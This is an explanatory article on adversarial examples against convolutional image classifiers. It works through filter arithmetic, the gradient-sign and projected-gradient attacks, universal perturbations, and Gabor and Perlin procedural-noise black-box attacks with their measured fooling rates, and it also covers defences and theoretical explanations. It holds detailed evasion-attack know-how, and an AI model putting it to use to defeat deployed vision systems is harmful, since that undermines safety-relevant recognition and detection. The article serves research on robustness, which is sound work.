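# Why convolutional filters respond to structured noise, and how adversarial examples use it

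## Convolutional filters and adversarial perturbations

A convolutional neural network recognises images by passing them through layers of small learned filters. These networks became the dominant method for image recognition after 2012. In 2013, researchers showed that adding a faint, well-chosen pattern to a photograph can change the network's answer, even though a person still sees the same object. Many of these patterns are regular and look like stripes, waves or swirls. They are called structured noise, to distinguish them from the speckle produced by changing every pixel independently at random. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) added one such pattern to a picture of a tabby cat. The network had given "tabby" a probability of 0.706. With the pattern added, its top prediction was "shower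 curtain", at 0.236.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. With the usual 8 bits per number, each value runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore contains 150,528 numbers.

A filter, or kernel, is a much smaller grid of numbers called weights. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the operation: the filter slides across the image, and at each position one multiplies every weight by the image value beneath it and adds up the products. Take this filter for vertical edges:

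$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

On a flat patch where all nine values are 100, the left column contributes −300 and the right column +300, so the output is 0. The output is also 0 on any other flat patch, however bright. On an edge with 50 in the left and middle columns and 200 in the right, the left column contributes −150 and the right column +600, so the output is 450. On the mirror image of that edge, bright on the left and dark on the right, the output is −450.

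For a colour image the filter has a separate grid of weights for each colour, and the results add up to a single number per position (so a 3 by 3 colour filter has 27 weights). In symbols, the output at row i and column j is

$$y(i,j)=b+\sum_{c}\sum_{p,q} w_c(p,q)\,x_c(i+p,\,j+q),$$

where c runs over the colours, p and q over the cells of the filter, and b is a learned constant. The outputs at all positions form a new grid, the feature map. A layer applies many filters side by side and so produces many feature maps, which serve as the channels of the next layer's input just as red, green and blue serve the first. A filter in the second layer thus combines the outputs of the first-layer filters, and no longer works on colours directly. "Channel" is also the ordinary word for one filter's output over all positions.

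Because the weights stay the same wherever the filter goes, an edge filter responds to edges everywhere in the picture.

The network then passes the weighted sum through a rectifier, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x). This keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the 450 above is unchanged and the −450 becomes 0. The example filter therefore responds only to edges that go from dark to bright. Trained networks often contain a second filter with the opposite weights, which responds to edges that go from bright to dark.

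Two further operations, striding and pooling, shrink the feature maps. The stride is how far the filter moves at each step. A 3 by 3 filter on a 5 by 5 grid has nine positions at stride 1 and four at stride 2. Dumoulin and Visin point out that a stride of 2 is equivalent to computing the output at stride 1 and keeping every second value in each direction. Pooling slides a window over a feature map and replaces the values in the window with one number, usually their maximum or average.

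*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from AlexNet's five highest-scoring categories on 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Its first layer applies 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels and three colours deep, at a stride of 4. This produces 96 feature maps of 55 by 55, or 290,400 numbers. Four more convolutional layers follow, with pooling after some of them, and then three layers in which every output depends on every input. The last layer produces a score for each of the 1,000 categories. The softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the network labels the image with the category that has the largest number.

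The weights begin as random numbers. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct category a low probability.

The resulting first-layer filters are easy to inspect because each can be printed as a tiny colour picture. AlexNet's 96 filters are mostly patches of parallel stripes at various angles and widths, along with some coloured blobs. Other networks learn similar filters. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) reports that first layers tend to develop either colour blobs or Gabor filters, whatever the loss function and natural image dataset. A Gabor filter is a wave that fades out towards its edges, so it looks like a few soft stripes.

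Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how strongly a whole first layer responds to each spatial frequency, that is, to patterns with more or fewer light-dark cycles over a given distance. Layers with random starting weights respond about equally to all frequencies. Trained layers respond most to intermediate frequencies and little to very fine or very coarse patterns, and this profile hardly depends on the starting weights (correlations of 0.97 and above between runs). Two of their experiments count against the idea that networks develop this profile because they need it to recognise objects. Networks with a first layer frozen at its random values performed almost as well as fully trained ones. Networks trained on random labels, where there is no object category to learn, acquired nearly the same profile, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96.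 Chowers and Weiss attribute the profile to the statistics of small image patches, combined with the way gradient-based training works.

### Small changes and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change the network's output but not a person's answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies the use of such inputs against a trained network as an "evasion attack" and describes current machine-learning systems as still vulnerable to attacks of this general kind.

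Two measures of how small a perturbation is are common. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. The l-2 size is the perturbation's ordinary geometric length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Authors write the limit on size as epsilon (ε). Under an l-infinity limit of 10/255, no value may change by more than 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, about 4% of the range, so a mid-grey pixel at 128 may end up anywhere from 118 to 138. Some authors write this limit as 10 and others as 0.039, depending on whether they count pixel values from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1.

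Limits on the two sizes allow different perturbations. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used an l-infinity limit of 10 in some experiments and an l-2 limit of 2,000 in others, both about 4% of the corresponding size of an average image (roughly 250 and 50,000). On a 224 by 224 image, a perturbation that changes every value by 10 has an l-2 length of about 3,900, which exceeds the l-2 limit. That limit does allow about 20 pixels to change from black to white, which the l-infinity limit forbids. An l-infinity limit suits a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and most work on structured noise uses it.

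### Finding a perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial examples and coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label for an image and ran an optimisation routine to find the smallest change, measured by l-2 length, that would produce that label. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was close to the original and hard to distinguish from it by eye. They made AlexNet classify a random selection of photographs as "ostrich". Random noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, whereas adversarial changes around one sixteenth as strong left none.

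That search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who put the weakness down to how nearly linear these networks are, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each value in the image, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image, the reverse of training. The method uses only the sign of each entry and moves each value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε at 10, a value of 128 becomes 138 if raising it increases the loss and 118 if lowering it does. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method on a convolutional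 network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and reached an error rate of 87.15% with ε at 0.1, on data they had rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

One step is crude, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

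$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big),$$

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, α the step length, L the loss and S the set of allowed perturbations. The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns the image to the nearest allowed point. For an l-infinity limit this is just clipping: if ε is 10 and a value that began at 128 has reached 139, projection puts it back to 138. (The name says descent although the loss goes up; the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.) Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and got final losses that clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. Robustness tests have leaned on the method ever since, though clustering of this sort cannot rule out a rare, much worse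 perturbation that the search never reaches.

### One image or many, weights or queries

All of these procedures make a perturbation for one image. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that changes the network's answer on a large share of images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build one by going through a set of images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, they compute the smallest extra change that would, add it to the pattern, and project the result back within the size limit. They repeat this over the whole set until the pattern changes enough of the labels. The pattern also works on new images. One built from only 500 images, fewer than one for each ImageNet category, changed the labels of more than 30% of unseen images for the GoogLeNet network. An attacker who has such a pattern can add it to any image without further computation.

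Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. Both gradient methods require the weights, which is called the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, caused errors this way by altering a single randomly chosen pixel or a small set of them. Black-box attacks usually need many queries, which cost money and may attract notice. The most query-efficient earlier method that Co and colleagues cite averaged 1,000 queries per image.

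An attacker without the target's weights can also train a substitute network on similar data, use the substitute's weights to compute adversarial images, and then use those images against the target. This works to the extent that perturbations transfer, meaning that a perturbation made for one network also causes errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between networks with different numbers of layers, and between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Transfer is partial and depends on the pair of networks. The universal pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for VGG-19 changed 77.8% of that network's labels and between 53% and 74% of the labels of five other networks, but the pattern for GoogLeNet changed only 39% to 46% of the labels of other networks.

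The best-known defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

For each training image, adversarial training finds the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed image. It has to generate new perturbations as the weights change. Random noise is not a substitute. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same maximum size left it between 86% and 91%.

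### Counting successes

The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when one adds the perturbation, regardless of the true label. The evasion rate is the share of perturbed images that get a wrong label, including any that the network would have got wrong anyway. Suppose a network is right on 75 of 100 images. A perturbation that leaves the images unchanged has a fooling rate of 0% and an evasion rate of 25%.

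This matters when reading old results. In the transfer experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, one simple classifier mislabelled 22.7% of the digits perturbed against another, but it also mislabelled 21.2% of clean training digits, so the first figure is little evidence of transfer. Papers also use the terms loosely. *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019) reports a "universal evasion rate", but its formula compares the predicted labels before and after perturbation without using the true labels, so it gives a fooling rate.

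### What a perturbation looks like

Neither rate depends on how the perturbation looks to a person, and discussions of adversarial examples often conflate three cases. In the first, the change is invisible, as in the ostrich examples, where Szegedy and colleagues had to magnify the differences tenfold to print them.

A perturbation can also be visible but meaningless to the viewer. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then computed the most damaging pattern that changed each pixel by no more than a quarter of the brightness range. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A viewer who sees the pattern on its own cannot easily recognise any connection to the shape of a 3 or a 7.

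Adversarial perturbations sometimes resemble recognizable objects. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes averaging the perturbations from several networks, after which frog-like shapes emerge. Tests with human viewers are needed to measure how often people can name such shapes. Published figures are a poor guide because researchers commonly brighten perturbations before publishing them, so a pattern that is obvious in a figure may have been invisible in the photograph.

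## How much more structured noise disturbs networks than random noise

In computer graphics, procedural noise is a pattern that a short formula generates from random numbers and a few settings. Film-makers and graphics programmers use it for clouds, smoke and other natural textures because it is fast to compute and needs little memory. It also resembles the universal perturbations that other researchers had computed from network weights, so Co and colleagues tested whether procedural noise with randomly chosen settings would fool networks without using their weights or gradients. They tested Gabor noise in a workshop study, and both Gabor and Perlin noise in a larger study.

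### Gabor noise

The building block is the Gabor kernel, the same fading wave that many first-layer filters resemble. The larger study by Co and colleagues defines it as

$$g(x,y)=e^{-\pi\sigma^2(x^2+y^2)}\cos\Big[\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}(x\cos\omega+y\sin\omega)\Big].$$

The cosine makes the stripes. Here λ is the wavelength, the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next, and ω is the direction in which the brightness varies. With λ at 8 and ω at 0, the cosine is 1 at the centre, −1 four pixels to the right and 1 again at eight pixels. It does not change from top to bottom, so the stripes are vertical. The exponential is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped hump that equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0, which makes the stripes fade out. How fast it falls depends on σ. (Both papers call σ the width of the Gaussian, though in the formula as printed a larger σ gives a narrower hump.)

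The next step scatters copies of the kernel over the image at random points (xᵢ, yᵢ) and adds them up:

$$S_{\text{gab}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{\xi}\sum_{n=1}^{\xi}\sum_i g\Big(x-x_i,\;y-y_i;\;\sigma,\lambda,\omega+\frac{n\pi}{\xi}\Big).$$

The whole number ξ, from 1 to 12, is the number of stripe directions. When ξ is 1, every copy points the same way and the image fills with roughly parallel stripes. Larger values give a texture that looks much the same in all directions. Overlapping copies partly cancel in some places, so a last step evens out the contrast until the pattern varies across its full range everywhere.

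### Perlin noise

Perlin noise starts from a grid laid over the image, with a random arrow of length 1 at each crossing. Every pixel lies in one square of the grid. For each of the square's four corners, one takes the offset from the corner to the pixel and multiplies it with the corner's arrow (a dot product), which gives a positive number if the pixel lies in the direction of the arrow. The pixel's value p is a weighted average of the four results. The weights come from the curve

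$$s(t)=6t^5-15t^4+10t^3,$$

where t runs from 0 at one side of the square to 1 at the other. A pixel a quarter of the way across takes about 10% of its value from the far side, and a pixel halfway across takes 50%. The curve is flat at both ends, so neighbouring squares join without a visible seam.

The result is a soft, cloudy texture. Co and colleagues add up several layers of it and pass the sum through a sine:

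$$S_{\text{per}}(x,y)=\sum_{n=1}^{\Omega}p\Big(\frac{2^{n-1}x}{\lambda_x},\frac{2^{n-1}y}{\lambda_y}\Big),\qquad G_{\text{per}}(x,y)=\sin\big(2\pi\,\phi\,S_{\text{per}}(x,y)\big).$$

λₓ and λᵧ are the horizontal and vertical spacing of the grid in pixels. Ω, from 1 to 4, is the number of layers, called octaves, each with half the grid spacing of the one before. The sine is a colour map that turns the cloud into bands. If φ is 36, a rise of 1/36 in the cloud's value takes the output through one full cycle from light to dark and back. The bands follow lines of equal value, like contour lines on a map, so they form swirls.

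### Gabor patterns on three networks

For the workshop study, Co and colleagues made 1,000 Gabor noise patterns with random settings and added each one to the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs, under an l-infinity limit of 12. For comparison, they made 1,000 random noise patterns that independently raise or lower every colour value by the full 12, which gives them the greatest l-2 length possible within the limit. If Gabor noise does more damage, the cause must therefore be its structure rather than its size.

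| Network | Gabor noise, median fooling rate | Gabor noise, middle half of patterns | Random noise, median fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 55.5% | 49.3–61.5% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 44.3–50.1% | 25.8% |
| Inception v3 | 34.9% | 32.8–36.9% | 13.2% |

A typical Gabor pattern changes about 2.6 times as many labels as random noise on VGG-19 and Inception v3, and 1.8 times as many on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise, so one cannot infer a network's sensitivity to Gabor noise from its sensitivity to random noise. The ten patterns that worked best on VGG-19 changed about 70% of its labels. They also did better than three quarters of all the patterns on the other two networks, changing 51% to 53% of labels on ResNet-50 and 38% to 39% on Inception v3.

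These rates are averages over images that varied widely in how easily their labels changed. On Inception v3, a quarter of the photographs changed label under at most 0.3% of the Gabor patterns, while another quarter did so under 65.6% or more. On VGG-19, the most sensitive quarter changed under at least 90% of the patterns. Random noise almost never changed the labels of about 60% of the images on all three networks. Co and colleagues did not check whether the network already had little confidence in its labels for the sensitive photographs, which would be the obvious explanation.

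### Perlin patterns and two more networks

The larger study raised the limit to 16, about 6% of the brightness range. Co and colleagues tested 1,000 Gabor patterns, 1,000 Perlin patterns and 10,000 random-noise patterns, again on 5,000 photographs. They added two versions of the network Inception ResNet v2, one of which had undergone adversarial training on gradient-based attacks.

Evasion rates include the errors a network makes without added noise. On Inception v3, the median rates were 27.0% for random noise, 49.1% for Gabor noise and 57.7% for Perlin noise. The network mislabels 22.3% of the clean photographs, so random noise added about 5 percentage points of error, Gabor noise 27 and Perlin noise 35. Perlin noise therefore added more than seven times as much error as random noise, although its evasion rate was only about twice as high.

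Some structured patterns are ineffective. The weakest Gabor pattern reached only 24.7%, below the weakest random pattern (26.0%), while the strongest Gabor and Perlin patterns reached 61.8% and 73.2%. A pattern that works well on one network usually works well on the others, with correlations of at least 0.80 between networks. The second column of figures below shows the results for a single Perlin pattern on all five networks.

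| Network | Clean error | One Perlin pattern | Any of 10,000 random patterns | Any of 1,000 Gabor patterns | Any of 1,000 Perlin patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 57.1% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 55.7% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 46.8% | 89.2% | 93.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 38.7% | 81.1% | 87.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 37.5% | 72.7% | 79.4% |

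In the three columns on the right, an image counts if any pattern in the set causes an error. The 98.3% figure in the paper's introduction is calculated this way, so it does not describe the effect of any single pattern. Random noise caused errors on far fewer images by this measure, even with ten times as many tries.

A different research group, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), got similar results with other types of noise in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and a limit of about 12. They tried Simplex noise, a relative of Perlin noise built on triangles instead of squares, and Worley noise, which divides the image into cells by setting each pixel's brightness according to its distance from the nearest of a set of random points. On VGG-19, the best Simplex variant had an evasion rate of 61.2%, and Worley noise with 100 points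 had 62.1%. On Inception v3, the rates were 50.7% and 63.4%. The most resistant of their four networks, one designed by an automated search, still misclassified 41.8% of the images under Worley noise.

Yan and colleagues also computed perturbations for Inception v3 by projected gradient descent and applied them to VGG-19. The evasion rate was 29.2%, about the error rate Co and colleagues measured for VGG-19 on clean images. So a perturbation fitted closely to one network and one image had almost no effect on another network, while a generic texture made that network misclassify most images.

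### Searching for the best settings

An attacker who can query the target can choose the noise settings by Bayesian optimisation instead of at random. This is practical because a Perlin pattern depends on only four numbers, whereas an image for Inception v3 contains 268,203. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and their results, predicts how untried settings would do, and next tries the one with the greatest expected improvement.

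Co and colleagues used this search to lower the probability that Inception v3 gave to the correct category, one image at a time. The attacker needs to see the probabilities, because the label alone gives the search too little information. With at most 100 queries per image, the search succeeded on 91.6% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Successful attacks took 7 queries on average, compared with about 36 for random settings. An established black-box attack that searches the whole image succeeded on 36.7% of images within 100 queries and on 73.6% within 1,000.

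The small search space also limits how often the Perlin attack can succeed. Allowing 1,000 queries instead of 100 raised its success rate only to 92.8%, presumably because no pattern it can generate works on the remaining images. The established attack surpassed it when allowed 10,000 queries, with a 96.9% success rate and an average of 888 queries.

The same search can look for a single pattern to use on every image. Using only 50 images, it found a Perlin pattern with an evasion rate of 71.4% on the 5,000 test photographs. That is no better than the best of 1,000 random draws, but the search needed fewer queries, converging within 100 patterns, or at most 5,000 queries.

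### An object detector

The object detector YOLO v3 draws a labelled box around each object it finds. Co and colleagues added their patterns to 1,000 everyday scenes and computed the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as it finds more objects and falls as it draws more false boxes. The score stayed around 0.34 under random noise. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns cut the score by half or more, and at least one Gabor pattern reduced it to 0.09.

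With the noise, the detector missed far more people, the most common category, but the boxes it drew around people were slightly more often correct. For zebras, it both missed more and made more false detections. Detection improved for backpacks, books and toasters, but the test had few examples of them.

### Which labels the noise produces

Some patterns push images towards objects that look like the pattern. When the most effective Gabor pattern fooled Inception v3, the network labelled the image "window screen" 37.8% of the time. Perlin noise often produced the labels "brain coral" (a coral with winding grooves), "maze" and "shower curtain".

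Most patterns have no such dominant label. Another Gabor pattern was nearly as effective, but its most frequent wrong label, "quilt", was given to only 6.0% of the images it fooled. The most frequent label covered at most 9% of the images for about 90% of the Gabor patterns, and at most 10% for about 80% of the Perlin patterns. Co and colleagues conclude that the patterns act on generic features which all categories share. If so, the label would depend as much on the photograph as on the noise. Their tabby cat example is consistent with this, since adding the noise made "shower curtain" the top label but left "tabby" second at 0.157, followed by "quilt" at 0.140. Still, a label that covers 5% of the images is heavily overrepresented, because an even spread over 1,000 categories would give each 0.1%.

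The scatter of labels may also explain why *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) seems to contradict these results. The paper reports that random versions of its attacks, one of which uses Gabor noise, have minimal effect on classifiers, and that only optimised versions cause confident errors. It illustrates this with example images instead of an error rate. Its attacks also aim at one chosen wrong label, which a random pattern rarely produces even if it often causes other errors.

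### Do the patterns act on low-level filters?

Co and colleagues propose that procedural noise works by exciting many of the low-level features that early layers detect (edges, stripes and blobs) at once. Their evidence is indirect. First-layer filters look like Gabor kernels. Khrulkov and Oseledets had computed perturbations that change the output of early layers as much as possible, and these also look like procedural noise. The patterns also transfer between networks and mostly do not favour any category.

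The likeness is suggestive, but nobody in either study measured how strongly any filter responded. The noise's transfer between networks does not show that these filters are responsible, because all five networks learned from the same photographs and may share features in later layers too. If matching the first-layer filters were all that mattered, Gabor noise, which consists of Gabor kernels, should disturb the networks more than Perlin noise, but it does not. Co and colleagues respond that Perlin noise looks like a more complex mixture of low-level features, but this argument also relies on appearance. Worley noise is effective too, although it has cells instead of stripes, so parallel stripes are not required.

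A direct test would be to record every channel's response to structured and random noise of equal size, then switch off the channels that respond most and check whether the errors go away. The workshop paper lists studying hidden-layer activations as future work.

### Thin stripes or broad ones

The evidence on stripe width is mixed. In the larger study, broad Gabor stripes did more damage than thin ones. The correlation between λ and the evasion rate was at least 0.52 on every network and 0.90 on the adversarially trained one. With Perlin noise, however, a higher φ, which makes thinner bands, was associated with more errors on the four ordinarily trained networks. Results from a simple defence support the Perlin finding. Co and colleagues retrained Inception v3 with a median filter in front, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours and so tends to erase thin lines. This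 lowered the typical evasion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points for Perlin noise but only 7 to 11 for Gabor noise.

The width of a Perlin band also depends on the grid spacing and the octaves, so the two settings are not exact opposites. A linear correlation would miss an effect that peaks at an intermediate width. If there is such a peak, very thin Gabor stripes and very broad Perlin bands could both be weak because their widths are far from it. This is a guess, and perturbations made of a single wave would test it more cleanly.

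In the workshop paper's formula, Co and colleagues multiply by λ where the larger study divides by it, which makes λ a frequency. But their experiments probably used λ as a wavelength, because they describe it as the thickness of the bands and drew it from the range 1.5 to 9. As frequencies, those values would mean more than one cycle per pixel, which is finer than an image can show. In that narrow range, λ correlated only weakly with the fooling rate on Inception v3. The larger study may have found a stronger correlation because it allowed wavelengths up to the full side of the image.

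### Newer networks

The ImageNet networks in these tests date from 2014 to 2017, and later research has mostly addressed different questions. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the tests, using a newer detector, YOLOv5. One Perlin noise setting lowered the detector's mean average precision on 999 traffic images from 0.289 to 0.164. The noise limit was 30, nearly twice that of the larger study, and the test included no random noise for comparison, so it cannot show how much the structure contributed.

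Other recent attacks keep the structure but optimise it with gradients. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts from Perlin noise, shapes it into fog over satellite images, and reports a success rate of up to 83.74% on networks other than the one used to compute the fog. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) limits the size of a perturbation by measuring it against a large set of overlapping Gabor waves. The resulting perturbations transfer between networks better than those from the standard attacks tested. Both results suggest that structure helps a perturbation transfer, but neither shows the effect of a randomly drawn pattern.

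*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) studies vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches instead of sliding small filters over it. A single optimised pattern, which often looks like a grid, disturbs several of these networks built for tissue images. The proposed explanation is that the pattern lines up with the patch borders. If so, the most damaging structure depends on how a network divides up its input, and stripes and swirls may not be the most damaging patterns for a network without convolutional filters.

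## Why a filter responds strongly to noise that matches its weights

A filter's output is a weighted sum, so noise η added to an image patch x changes it in a simple way. Before the rectifier, the output becomes

$$w\cdot(x+\eta)+b=(w\cdot x+b)+w\cdot\eta.$$

The last term is an inner product, the sum of each weight times the noise value beneath it. It does not depend on the image. Aghdam, Heravi and Puig (2017), in *Studying Stability of Different Convolutional Neural Networks Against Additive Noise*, use this property to analyse noise separately from the image it is added to.

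If no noise value may exceed ε, then each product is at most ε times the size of its weight. The noise reaches this maximum everywhere at once when it is +ε under every positive weight and −ε under every negative one, that is, when it copies the signs of the weights. So

$$|w\cdot\eta|\le\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 .$$

The sum of the absolute weights is called the l-1 norm. In *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019) prove that the bound holds across the whole feature map, because the filter has the same weights at every position. They use the bound to rank filters by vulnerability. The rectifier can shrink the change but cannot enlarge it.

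Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each noise value is +ε or −ε. The products mostly cancel, and their sum is zero on average. Its typical size (the standard deviation) is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}=\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2 .$$

The vertical-edge filter from the first section has six non-zero weights of size 1, so its l-1 norm is 6 and its l-2 norm is √6, or about 2.4. With ε at 10, matched noise changes the output by 60 and random noise typically by 24.

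The gap widens as filters grow. A filter of 7 by 7 pixels and three colours, as in ResNet-50's first layer, has 147 weights. If they all have the same magnitude m, the l-1 norm is 147m and the l-2 norm is √147 times m, or about 12.1m. Matched noise then moves the output about 12 times as far as random noise does, although both change every value by exactly ε. For any filter, this ratio is at most the square root of the number of weights.

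Real filters fall short of this because their weights differ in size. For a grey Gabor filter of the same dimensions, with stripes that repeat every 5 pixels and fade out with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, the ratio is about 8 because most of the outer weights are close to zero. A smooth wave of stripes lowers the ratio to roughly 6, since it reaches ε only at its crests and troughs and so produces about 79% of the maximum response even when perfectly aligned. Stripes of the wrong width or direction produce a weaker response. Grey stripes have no effect on a filter whose weights for the three colours cancel out.

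### What a repeating pattern adds

A patch of noise that copies the signs of a filter's weights excites the filter at one position. To excite it everywhere, the noise has to match at many overlapping positions, and stripes can do this. Take the edge filter again, on a flat grey image, and add vertical stripes two pixels wide: two columns raised by 10, two lowered by 10, and so on. From column to column, the output runs

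$$60,\;-60,\;-60,\;60,\;60,\;-60,\;-60,\;60,\;\dots$$

The filter's response to the stripes has the maximum possible magnitude at every position in the image. Its sign alternates because the stripes match the signs of the filter's weights at one position and are opposite to them at the next.

These outputs average to zero, so a later layer that averaged them would not detect the noise. The rectifier prevents this by replacing the −60s with zeros, which leaves 60, 0, 0, 60, with an average of 30. Random noise of the same size leaves an average of only 9.4. The flat image would give 0 everywhere without noise, but with the matching noise it produces the signal of a surface full of edges.

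The effect of the stripes depends on the image they are added to. Where the image alone gives the filter an output of 450, the stripes move it between 390 and 510, and the average is still 450. Where the image alone gives −450, the output after the rectifier is zero with or without the stripes. The stripes therefore change the average output mainly where the filter was near its threshold. The learned constant b shifts that threshold, and a b of −60 or lower would keep the rectified output at zero for stripes on a flat background.

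### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same inner product to explain adversarial examples in general. With 8 bits per value, a digital image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should give the same answer for two images whose values all differ by less than that. A linear classifier can still give different answers, because it computes one weighted sum over the whole image. If the image has n values and the weights have average magnitude m, matched noise of size ε in each value changes the sum by εmn.

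The limit ε on each value stays the same however many values there are, but the change in the sum grows in proportion to the number of values. In an image of 150,528 values, changes of 1/255 to each value can add up to 590 times the average size of a weight.

The argument also assumes that neural networks behave much like linear classifiers. A rectifier is linear on either side of zero, and designers prefer such components because they make networks easier to train. If networks do behave this way, a perturbation computed as though the network were linear should work on the real one. The main evidence for this is the success of the fast gradient sign method, which computes perturbations that way. Goodfellow and colleagues also tracked a network's class scores for a handwritten digit as they increased the perturbation size ε along a fixed direction. The scores changed almost linearly, and the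 network kept misclassifying the digit over a wide range of ε.

On this view, the direction of a perturbation matters more than its starting point, which would explain why one perturbation can work on many images. It would also explain transfer, if different networks learn similar weights from similar data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested transfer with digits perturbed to fool a deep network. When a linear classifier also misclassified one of these digits, it chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to a learned template, the figure was 54.3%. That network misclassified 55.4% of digits perturbed to fool it, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%.

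*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) rejects the argument from dimension. Tanay and Griffin argue that the weighted sum for the clean image also grows in proportion to n, so the perturbation's contribution is no larger relative to it. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to make them misclassify 99% of the digits looked equally strong.

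This seems right, but it leaves the comparison with random noise untouched. When n grows, the image's own contribution and the matched noise both grow with n, while random noise grows only with its square root. High dimension makes random noise weak. Whether matched noise is strong enough to change the answer depends on something else, namely how far the image is from the boundary between the classes. For a linear classifier, the smallest ε that moves image x to the boundary is

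$$\varepsilon_{\min}=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

A linear classifier can be perfectly robust by this measure. Tanay and Griffin trained one on images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier's weights were near zero on the left and near 1 on the right. The effect of matched noise adds up over all 5,000 pixels on the right, as Goodfellow and colleagues describe, but so does the difference between black and white. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and a person would also place that image halfway between the classes.

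They also dispute that the digit perturbations look meaningless, because they think the weights that separate 3s from 7s resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. These perturbations are also plainly visible, whereas deep networks fail under faint, fine-grained ones, so they consider the digits a poor model for what happens to photographs.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the classifier's boundary tilts. Training images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can put large weights on one of the directions with little variation and make no more errors on ordinary images, but its boundary then lies close to all of them. A small change in that direction is enough to move an image across the boundary.

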